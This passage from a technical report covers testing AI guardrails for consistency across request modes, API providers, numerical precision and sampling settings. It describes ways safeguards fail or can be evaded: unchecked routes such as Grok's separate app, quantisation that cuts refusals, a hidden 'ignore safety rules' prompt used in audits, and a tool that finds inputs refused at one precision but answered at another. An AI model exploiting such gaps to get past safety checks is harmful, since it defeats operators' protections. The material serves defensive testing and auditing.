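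The random sample is too small to show that such repairs are rare. If one change in 19 were a repair of this kind, a random sample of 55 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with any share up to roughly that level. The single case from the 300 pull requests doesn't give a rate either, because the search excluded 273 of them based on their wording alone.

Liao chose the 18 cases partly because they were practical to reproduce, and says they do not measure prevalence. Every case began with an existing repair, so the collection can't include failures that nobody has noticed. Liao used each repair to work out where to put the canary and how the system should behave. The cases also don't show a working check breaking later, because Liao tested only the versions on either side of each repair.

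### Would comparing modes have found them?

Someone looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to compare with, but can use a second execution mode instead if that mode handles the canary correctly.

This approach works best on surface failures. A tester can send the same canary sentence in both the old and new request formats. If the guardrail reads only the old format, it catches the canary only in that format. But the method needs two modes that can carry the same material, and an image sent to a guardrail that reads only text has no counterpart in a text-only interface.

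Differential testing is less certain to reveal carrier failures. It would have exposed the Invariant bug if one mode had presented the forbidden tool call on its own and another had presented it inside a message. If every mode wraps tool calls in the same way, every mode loses the finding, so comparing them reveals no difference.

Ordinary responses rarely expose authority failures, because the text of a response and its structured field normally describe the same action. A check that reads the wrong one usually still returns the right verdict, so a tester may replay thousands of recorded responses without seeing the modes disagree. To expose the bug, the tester has to construct a response in which the two fields differ and run it in two modes that read different fields.

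Comparing outputs from two modes will miss the NeMo bug if both modes share the faulty conversion, because each will deliver the forbidden text. A tester can still find the bug with a single run if the run records a match, the operator has enforcement turned on, and the text arrives anyway.

The table applies Liao's two checks to these situations.

| Fault | One mode | Other mode | What exposes it |
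|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's missing name | Seen and acted on (stream) | Neither (complete response) | Comparing the modes |
| LiteLLM's wrong label | Seen and acted on (stream) | Neither (complete response) | Comparing the modes, with material forbidden only in output |
| A faulty conversion that both modes use | Seen, not acted on | Seen, not acted on | Comparing verdict and enforcement in one run |
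| A route that the check doesn't cover in either mode | Neither | Neither | Knowing in advance that the check should catch the canary |

LiteLLM documents an example of the last row. Bedrock can check whether an answer agrees with a source text, but only if it receives the source and the question along with the answer. By default, LiteLLM sends only the answer, so the policy "never blocks anything". An operator could configure the policy, compare streamed with complete responses and find perfect agreement, yet have no protection. A canary would reveal the problem in either mode, because the tester already knows that the policy should catch the canary.

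Some settings can even create false agreement between modes. LiteLLM has an option to skip rechecking parts of a conversation that have already passed. It stores each approved piece of the user's text for the rest of the session, up to 24 hours by default. If the guardrail wrongly approves a prompt in one mode and a tester then sends the same prompt through a working mode in the same session, LiteLLM skips the second check and both modes appear to approve the prompt. Giving each run its own session prevents this.

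Comparing modes could therefore have exposed both LiteLLM bugs and some of the failures in each of Liao's families, if the tester chose suitable material and settings. These cases do not show that the method finds such bugs in practice, because Liao began with known fixes and the fix for the missing name refers to a user's complaint.

### Why ordinary tests miss such bugs

*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024 in two widely used libraries for language models. There were 230 in Transformers, which developers use to load, train and run models, and 83 in vLLM, which is designed to run them quickly. Neither library is guardrail software, but like a safety wrapper, both have to connect many components that change often.

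The most common cause was misuse of an interface between components, which accounted for 32% of the bugs in Transformers and 48% in vLLM. This category includes passing a wrong value and leaving out a necessary call. LiteLLM's two bugs would fit it well, since one passed the wrong label and the other omitted the step that copies the guardrail's name. Incorrectly implemented algorithms came second, at 30% and 33%, though they had been the most common cause in older machine learning software.

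About half the bugs caused crashes. In 37% of the Transformers bugs and 43% of the vLLM bugs, the program kept running and gave wrong results. This share may be higher for safety wrappers, because an application can usually continue without a guardrail's result, while a program often has to stop when a required number is missing.

Both libraries have large test suites, with 7,748 usable test functions between them. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that tests had caught only 14 of the 230 bugs in Transformers when the bugs first entered the code. That figure understates how many bugs the tests catch, because a bug caught before the faulty code joins the library needs no later repair and is therefore unlikely to appear in a collection of repairs.

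To find out why the tests had missed so many bugs, the team ran the tests on 139 of them. For 32%, no test ran the faulty function. For 42%, a test ran the function but not in the circumstances that triggered the bug. For the remaining 26%, the tests ran every faulty line but still didn't detect the error.

The largest group is the most relevant to execution modes. Some functions have dozens of settings, and developers often test only one combination. For example, one model could store intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. The bug appeared only when this storage was on, and the tests always left it off. A guardrail test that always uses streaming, or always names the guardrail in the request, has the same weakness. Running it again in another mode takes little work and may reach code that no test has run.

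Running tests in more modes would not by itself catch the bugs that tests reached but didn't detect, because those tests checked the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in a function that changes the size of a model's vocabulary. The bug discarded the scaling that the model applies to its internal representation of each word. The tests passed because they checked only that the new vocabulary had the right size, not that the scaling was still there. A test of NeMo's pattern guardrail that checked only for a match would also have passed.

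Comparing results can supply the missing check, and about 21% of vLLM's tests already do this, often using outputs from Transformers as the reference. Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM may inherit errors from Transformers this way.

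## The same model from different providers and in different products

Libraries such as vLLM let any company run a model whose weights (its learned parameters) are public, but running a large one is expensive. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that the smallest recommended setup for one version of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 needs 16 high-end graphics processors. Many users therefore rent such models from a provider that didn't develop them. If an operator switches provider, or its gateway does so automatically, the model's name stays the same but its behaviour may change.

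### What a second provider can change

Even with the same public weights, at least six things can differ:

- The prompt template may differ. A provider has to turn a conversation into one long text, with markers that show who wrote what. If the markers aren't the ones the model saw in training, it may follow the operator's safety instructions less reliably.
- The provider may store the weights with fewer digits to save money, a practice known as quantisation, which changes some outputs.
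- The context limit, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, may be shorter. If the provider silently drops the oldest part of a long conversation, the operator's instructions may go with it.
- The software that recognises tool calls may differ. A model writes a tool call as text, and the provider's software moves it into a structured field. If the software misses a call, a guardrail that reads only the structured field receives nothing to check.
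- The provider may add its own safety wrapper, which can block text that another provider would deliver.
- The provider may serve a different model under the same name.

This also applies to guardrails, because some, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, are open-weight models. An operator who runs the same classifier through one provider for live requests and another for batch jobs may get different verdicts on the same text, even if the wrapper works correctly.

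Wu and colleagues describe an advertised service as

C = (m, ν, q, φ, E),

where m is the model family, ν the version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for generating and serving text, and E the behaviour of the interface, including the format of tool calls. An outsider who sees only text can find that a service doesn't match C, but can't prove which part is responsible.

### Provider differences in late 2025

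Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured the differences among such services from October to December 2025. They combined a sample of request logs with price lists, speed measurements and tests of the providers' interfaces. The data came from AI Ping, which routes requests among providers and listed 29 of them.

For popular models, most list prices were within 5% of the official price, but the services varied much more. Some providers responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, and others to nearly 5%. Context limits for the same model also differed. In tests of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's request format for a given model, and 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Guardrail code written for Anthropic's format may therefore not work with most providers.

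Error handling matters most when comparing safety layers. When a request failed, some providers returned the success code 200 with a body that was empty or contained an error message. A tester could easily mistake an empty body for a safety block. Li and colleagues give only rough labels, such as "very high" or "occasional", for how often failed requests returned code 200.

Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers think choosing among providers is worthwhile, so their estimate that routing reduced the cost of one model by 37.8% should be treated with some caution. They list safety wrappers among the things that can differ between providers but did not measure them. They also found that speeds changed between the first weeks a model was offered and the end of the study, so a comparison of two providers should test both at about the same time.

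### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Before attributing a difference to a provider's safety wrapper, a tester needs to know whether the underlying model is the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical way to check. The tester collects responses from a trusted reference copy and from the provider's service, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

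Because models choose words partly at random, the test compares how similar the responses are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. For a given prompt, let y and y′ be two responses from the reference copy, and z and z′ two from the service. Let k be the share of positions at which two responses have the same character. The distance between the sets is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

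where E is an average over pairs and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Say that reference responses match each other at 40% of positions, service responses match each other at 44%, and the match across the two sets is only 30%. The distance is then 0.40 + 0.44 − 0.60 = 0.24. If both sets came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero. To find out whether 0.24 could be chance, the tester can shuffle all the responses between the two sets many times and recompute the distance. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large, the two sources probably differ.

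In simulations with an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised or watermarked models. The test was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models as served by nine companies, for a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). The test flagged 11 endpoints because their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights, in some cases about as much as a different model's would have. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that changes outputs. The endpoints may have changed since, but the study showed that an outsider could run such a test for less than a dollar.

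### The rank-based test, step by step

Sending the same prompt ten times has a drawback: a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and use the genuine model for those requests only. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. It works as follows:

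1. Send 100 prompts to the service once each, and to a local reference copy 100 times each.
2. Score every response with the reference copy, which ranks all possible next tokens at each point in a text. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. A response made up entirely of the reference copy's first choices scores log 1 = 0, and less expected words raise the score.
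3. For each prompt, calculate the share of the 100 reference scores that are lower than the service's score, and add a random fraction of any ties. Call this share r.
4. Sort the n values of r from lowest, r₍₁₎, to highest, r₍ₙ₎, and measure how far they are from an even spread between 0 and 1:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

5. Conclude that the models differ if a value of ω² this large would occur less than 5% of the time with identical models.

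If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference responses, so the values of r should be evenly spread. With 100 prompts, a perfectly even spread gives ω² = 1/1,200. If the service always chose more predictable words than the reference copy, every r would be 0 and ω² would be 33.3. The 5% threshold is about 0.46.

To measure the test's power, Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that answers only some requests with an altered model. They varied the share of requests answered this way from none to all and averaged the power over that range. A perfect test would score about 1, and one that reported a change at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The table compares their test with Gao and colleagues' method, each using 100 requests to the service.

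| What the provider secretly used | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A hidden prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test did much better than chance on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, so a pass doesn't rule out mild quantisation. Hidden prompts of the kind in the last row were much easier to detect, because they also changed the answers to ordinary questions.

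On commercial services, the rank-based test found clear differences for a small Llama model at two providers, Nebius and Novita, and no significant difference for Gemma at Nebius. Mistral on Hugging Face's service passed the rank-based test but failed Gao and colleagues' test in every trial. A missing space at the start of each response caused the failures by shifting every later character one position. After the team restored the space, the model passed both tests.

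The rank-based test needs a local copy of the genuine model, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested it against a provider that knows how it works.

### An audit of resellers in 2026

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also works for closed models. It uses factual questions at the limit of a model's knowledge, most of them with numerical answers. The official model tends to repeat its answer, even when the answer is wrong, while other models often answer differently. When queried again, four reference models repeated 84% to 93% of their recorded answers, and other models matched 44% to 79% of them.

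The auditor first measures how often the official model disagrees with its own recorded answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this was 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for sampling error, the method uses the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, about 4.4% here, and flags a service only if its disagreement rate is significantly higher than that bound. One reseller's version of Sonnet disagreed on 43.8% of the questions. Another's disagreed on 5.4%, which is above the bound but not by enough to be flagged.

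The audit flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six anonymous reseller platforms, although two were close to the threshold. Six of the seven sold Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the audit flagged the lower-priced version on five of them and the higher-priced version on only one. That pattern fits a reseller substituting a cheaper model to save money, but Fang and colleagues treat a flag as grounds for investigation, not as proof.

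They also compared auditing methods on services that ran the genuine model with various role prompts, temperatures and added documents. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29 of 30 such services, and the new method flagged none. Those 29 flags are false alarms for someone who wants to know which model is running, but the outputs may really have differed.

This trade-off is useful for testing a safety layer. Fang and colleagues designed their questions to give the same result despite changes around the model, so a pass is evidence that the model is the same but provides almost no evidence about the wrapper. If two providers both pass and then block different texts, different wrappers become a more likely explanation than different models.

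### What equal and unequal outputs mean for safety

A service can fail an equality test and still work just as well. Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to DeepSeek models and found little relation between a route's deviation from the reference and its accuracy on difficult science questions. But routes with occasional large deviations did worse on long command-line tasks, where one bad step can ruin the result. None of these measurements covers safety, so a failed test doesn't show that a service's guardrails are weaker, though it is a reason to compare them directly.

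A pass can be just as uninformative about guardrails, because they rarely act on ordinary text. Suppose a provider adds a guardrail that blocks one ordinary request in 1,000. The chance that it blocks none of a tester's 100 prompts is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Blocking one would change only one of 100 ranks, which is very unlikely to affect the result.

Comparing providers can give a different result for prompts that a guardrail is likely to act on than for other prompts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the makers don't offer it. They applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of these services. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three passed on competition mathematics and failed on two collections of harmful requests. An auditor who used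 only the mathematics questions would have missed the difference. The cause could be a different wrapper, different settings or a different model.

Equality tests on text also leave out much of what the safety layer handles. Wu and colleagues warn that a service can closely match the reference on short texts and still fail at tool calls or image processing.

### Measuring safety across providers

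Zhang and colleagues also come closest to measuring the safety of one named model across services. They sent disguised harmful requests to three models through the official providers and the three shadow APIs, and another AI model scored each response for harmfulness. The shadow APIs scored lower in some cases and higher in others. With one type of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. With another type, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one of the shadow APIs, though both scores are very low.

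The lower Gemini score doesn't necessarily mean better protection. On the same shadow APIs, the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%, and a service that answers medical questions badly may answer harmful requests badly too. The services may also have been running other models. The team tried to identify the models behind 24 endpoints from their responses, and 11 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised, although the endpoints advertised as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model on all three services. The scores also don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a wrapper.

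These uncertainties affect safety research. The team found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs. If such a paper measures how well a model resists attacks, its results may not hold for the official service.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 different models refused 141 prompts about protein research, from harmless to potentially dangerous. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The researchers attribute this mainly to how users reach the models, including the filters around them, and not to the weights alone. What they count as a refusal can include what this report calls a block.

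Some of their evidence supports that reading. Rewording the system prompt changed the Anthropic models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points and the other tested models' rates by 27 to 87 points, as one might expect if a separate filter made many of Anthropic's decisions. They also note that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason label, but this is weaker evidence because judge models appear to have assigned the labels. The main difficulty is that the company and the model changed together. Sending the same prompts to one Claude model through both Anthropic and Amazon would help to separate their effects.

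No published study seems to have counted refusals and blocks separately, on a large scale, for one model across several authorised providers, so it is unknown how often changing the provider changes what gets blocked. Such a study would have to prevent the gateway from switching providers between requests. Fang and colleagues did this for their reference answers by fixing the provider and turning off automatic fallback.

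### Faults on Anthropic's serving platforms

The same model can also behave differently within one company. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Its stated goal is that users get the same quality from each. In August and early September 2025, users complained of poor or inconsistent answers, and Anthropic traced the problem to three separate faults, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

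- A routing error related to the context window affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong configuration on TPU servers corrupted outputs from Opus 4 and 4.1 for a few days, and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- A bug in the compiler for TPUs affected the step that picks out the most likely next tokens. It affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

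Anthropic explained that "each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. InfoQ's report is about answer quality and doesn't mention any guardrail failures.

Two of the faults involved TPUs, so running the same prompts on TPUs and on another platform might have exposed them. The compiler bug is the kind of fault Csmith was built to find. But rounding can also make the platforms' text differ, so a test would have to separate those differences from those caused by faults.

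A mode that fails only occasionally can pass a short comparison. The routing error affected only some requests. Even in the worst hour, when it affected 16% of them, there was a 17% chance that none of a tester's ten requests would be affected (0.84¹⁰). If the error had affected 1% of requests, that chance would have been 90%.

Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them in more places. The software developer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, and noted that the published test for the compiler bug prints its outputs without checking them.

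### Grok's image restrictions on X and in the separate app

xAI's model Grok is available on the social network X and through its own website and app. In early January 2026, xAI faced widespread condemnation because Grok had produced undressed images of women and children. By 9 January, most users on X were seeing a message from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images in the separate app without a subscription.

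According to TechSpot (2026), the restriction stopped free users only when they made the request in a public reply to the Grok account. Image editing remained available on X's desktop site and in its app.

Within a week, X announced that it would prevent all users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing where this is illegal. The announcement covered the Grok account and Grok within X. Matthews (2026) pointed out in *The Washington Times* that it didn't mention the separate Grok site. He cited Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics, who had found that the site still produced nudity that Grok on X did not. PBS also reported that the separate app was still generating explicit images.

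These reports describe only what users could produce, so they don't show whether the separate app had no guardrail for such images, one with looser settings, or one whose verdicts had no effect. It is also unclear whether xAI meant the new policy to apply to that app. If it did, this was one of Liao's surface failures, in which a route has no check.

xAI could have looked for such gaps without producing an abusive image. A tester would list every route to the image generator, including public replies, the desktop site, X's app and the separate app, and send a harmless canary request through each. The legal restriction adds another setting to test, because the same request on the same route should get a different result in different countries. A tester who works from only one country would not find out whether the block works in the others.

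## Numerical precision, batch size and sampling settings

Even on one company's servers, a model can answer the same prompt in different words each time. Some of this variation is deliberate, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. But answers can still differ with that randomness turned off, because computers round when they add.

### How rounding can change a word

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 100, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds from left to right, it rounds to 100 after every step and ends with 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, which sum to 100.8 and round to 101. Both results follow the machine's rules, although the exact answer is 101.1.

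A real model keeps more digits, but it does a huge number of such sums for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the graphics processor divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that number of requests. It may split one sum among several parts of the chip when there are few requests, and give each sum to a single part when there are many. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The content of the other users' requests makes no difference (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*).

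The last of these sums give every possible next token a score, and at temperature 0 the model picks the token with the highest score. Suppose "Sorry" scores 12.41 and "Sure" scores 12.40. If a different order of addition lowers the score for "Sorry" by 0.02, the reply starts with "Sure" instead. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the reply may also change.

To measure how texts diverge in practice, Gond and colleagues gave a Llama model 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. In most of the cases they plotted, the two replies matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

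In the best-known demonstration, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

A tester can't count on reproducing a particular difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which reported the divergence at token 58 with a batch size of 8, also describes a later repetition in which the same model produced only one distinct text.

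### Identical outputs and their price

He and colleagues' remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) defines the property for a single step of the computation. If F(x, B) is the output for request x when the hardware computes it as part of group B, the step is batch-invariant if

F(x, B) = F(x, B′)

for all groups B and B′ that contain x, wherever x stands in them. With this method, all of He and colleagues' 1,000 runs gave the same text.

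The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted the method, but it's slower because the hardware can no longer use the fastest way of dividing up each sum. Gond and colleagues found that it cut SGLang's throughput by 24% to 36% when processing large sets of requests offline. In another test, a server handling 11 requests generated a combined 931 tokens per second. When one request needed a reproducible answer, all 11 had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

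Newer methods are designed to avoid this penalty. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size windows and discards everything after the first token that doesn't match. It does this only for requests that need it, such as safety audits and regression tests. In the example with 11 requests, it reached 911 tokens per second. CoRun instead pads the work to a standard size, so the hardware can still use most of its fast methods.

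If the whole system uses batch-invariant computation, a tester can rule out batch size as the cause of any remaining difference. This setup is good for finding wrapper bugs, but it can't measure how often users' answers vary, because the test runs on a different code path from the one that serves users.

### Batch size and refusals

Changes in wording rarely turn a refusal into an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the responses of three small models at different batch sizes, always at temperature 0. Scoring software reported a changed result for 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the knowledge and reasoning tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as misreading a reworded refusal. Correcting for these lowered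 the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.4%, though these figures rely on automated scoring and may be too high for the same reason. The models whose wording changed most often also had the most changes in safety results. Models switched from answering to refusing about twice as often as the reverse, so a larger batch size didn't simply make them less safe.

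The clearest evidence that the order of addition was responsible comes from Kadadekar's rerun of 55 cases in which the scored result had changed before. With ordinary vLLM, 22 changed again, but with batch-invariant computation turned on, none did, and the responses were identical word for word. The test covered only three small models on one kind of hardware.

Even a 0.16% rate of differences caused by batch size can obscure a real bug in a cross-mode test. If a tester generates 10,000 new responses in each of two modes, batch size alone could produce about 16 cases where one mode refuses and the other answers, while a wrapper bug that affects one response in 2,000 would add only five.

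### Quantised models

Quantisation causes much larger rounding errors, and they are the same on every run. A model's weights usually take 16 bits each. In a 4-bit version, the software rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which makes the model about a quarter of the size. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, for instance, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Each group of neighbouring weights has its own scale, so a group of small weights gets finer steps than a group of large ones.

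*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit versions. The table gives the results for prompts that didn't include the start of a reply. SORRY-Bench is a set of requests that a model should refuse, some of them reworded.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, original → 4-bit | Change in answers on SORRY-Bench, percentage points | Harmless requests refused, original → 4-bit |
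|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% → 4.3% | +3.2 | 26.0% → 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% → 4.4% | −5.0 | 17.2% → 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% → 0.5% | +3.8 | 17.6% → 18.8% |

The two Qwen models answered more SORRY-Bench requests after quantisation, and the Llama model answered fewer. In the other two columns, only the rise from 1.6% to 4.3% remained statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

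To find out why the direction differed, Kaya tested versions of two of the models with errors of the same size but a different pattern, made by shuffling the real rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. On harder prompts, where the real 4-bit versions had shifted clearly, these controls shifted in both directions, and their average shift was close to zero. The shift therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit versions of the same model may behave differently.

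*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. Seven of the 11 refused 12 to 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model, although a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose. An operator who checked only text quality could have approved all seven. In the common formats from 8 bits down to one called Q4_K_M, refusals changed by less than three points.

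The two studies reached opposite results for Llama 3.2 3B converted with GPTQ. After conversion, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 21 percentage points in Kadadekar's version, while the share answered fell by five points in Kaya's. The studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to test the exact file in use rather than rely on the name of the method.

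A nearly unchanged refusal rate can also hide many changes in individual responses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the model's working memory of the conversation instead of its weights. With 4-bit rounding, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell from 35.6% to 33.4%, a net loss of seven refusals. But the model answered 23 requests that it had refused before, so it must also have refused about 16 that it had previously answered. At 2 bits, average refusal rates also fell sharply, and most of the models for which the paper gives figures answered more than 70% of the requests they had refused before.

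*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presented PrecisionDiff, a tool that searches for inputs that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another. It succeeded for 64% to 100% of the prompts tried on four older open models. These results prove that such inputs exist, but they do not measure how often ordinary inputs diverge, because the tool altered each input over many rounds to make the two precisions disagree.

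### Temperature and random seed

Most systems add randomness on purpose. If token i has score sᵢ, the model picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1, the model picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time, and at T = 0.3 only 3% of the time. As T approaches 0, that share falls to zero. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. With the same seed and otherwise identical computation, the model makes the same choices again.

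In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four mid-sized open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial answer or full answer. At temperature 1, the five responses did not all receive the same label for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model tested.

At temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding on the GPUs. All five responses were identical for 73% of the requests to Llama 3.1, but for only 18% of those to Qwen 2.5. Larsen's rates of change are much higher than Kadadekar's for batch size, but Larsen compared five runs instead of two, counted a move from refusal to partial answer as a change, and didn't check the labels by hand.

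Instability varied by topic. In the Llama results, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the requests about self-harm were unstable. A test set full of borderline requests will therefore produce far more random disagreement than one of clear cases.

A higher temperature makes individual decisions less consistent, but it doesn't always make a model less safe on average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found more harmful answers at temperature 0.7 than at 0 for every Llama-based model it tested, and no clear effect for Mistral-based ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of unsafe answers from one version of the open model OLMo 3 stayed broadly stable up to temperature 1.

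Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of models. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same models twice at temperature 0 with the same recorded settings. A retrained model gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the original in one evaluation and 5.5 points less often in the other. For their main results, they instead used eight randomly sampled responses per prompt.

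### When the guardrail is itself a model

All these refusal rates describe the model that answers the user. Replay removes variation from that model, but not from the guardrail. Many guardrails are also language models and run on the same kind of hardware, with their own batch size, precision and sometimes temperature.

Rounding should affect a guardrail that returns a single label or score less than a model that writes hundreds of tokens, because small differences can't build up over a long output. It matters mainly when the score is close to the threshold. If the guardrail blocks at 0.5, the same text might score 0.4999 on a quiet server and 0.5001 on a busy one. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning before deciding is probably more sensitive to rounding, because one changed token can change the reasoning that follows.

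Temperature can have a much larger effect. Suppose a guardrail gives "unsafe" a probability of 60%. At temperature 0 it returns "unsafe" every time, apart from rounding effects. At temperature 1 it returns "unsafe" in 60% of runs, and two runs on the same text give different labels 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

Larsen's labelling model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes labelled identical responses differently. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 sets of five identical responses from Qwen 2.5, but to only 1 of 643 from Llama 3.1. A tester therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one model's responses will hold for another's.

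Quantising the guardrail in only some modes causes inconsistencies that repeat on every run. If an operator runs a 16-bit classifier on live requests and a 4-bit version on batch jobs, some texts will get one verdict live and another in the batch job. Repeated runs can't expose the cause because each version is consistent with itself, so the tester has to know which model file each mode loads.

### Which differences need a repair

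Whether such a difference is a defect depends on where it arises and what the operator has promised. When a newly generated answer differs because of batch size or seed, the difference is noise in a test of the wrapper, and replay removes it. The variation may still be a weakness in the product. If a model refuses a request in 90% of runs, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Fixing that requires better model training or a stricter guardrail, because changes to the wrapper's streaming code would not help.

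A guardrail that samples its verdict at a temperature above 0 is usually defective, and setting the temperature to 0 fixes it. Running a guardrail at different precisions in two modes is a defect if the operator promised the same protection in both. The operator can load the same file everywhere or, if memory doesn't allow that, test each version separately and adjust its threshold. A 4-bit answering model whose refusal rate on harmful requests is 20 percentage points lower than that of the higher-precision version also needs fixing, even if the wrapper works perfectly, because the guardrails have to catch everything the model no longer refuses.

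Differences in verdict caused by rounding near a guardrail's threshold are usually noise, and aren't worth the effort of removing unless an auditor needs exactly reproducible verdicts. The tester needs the scores as well as the verdicts to recognise these cases. If the threshold is 0.5, scores of 0.4999 in one mode and 0.5001 in the other suggest rounding. A score of 0.98 in one mode and no score at all in the other means a check probably didn't run.

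## Telling a bug from random variation

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts through two modes, and they disagree about whether to block 180 of them. Two identical modes could disagree that often by chance, so the count alone doesn't show that there is a bug.

### Comparing a mode with itself

If a system blocks a prompt with probability p on each independent run, two runs disagree when the first blocks and the second doesn't, or the reverse. The probability of this is

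p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the expected disagreement rate is 18%, or about 180 of 1,000 such prompts. A tester rarely knows p, but can measure the disagreement rate directly by running one mode twice on the same prompts.

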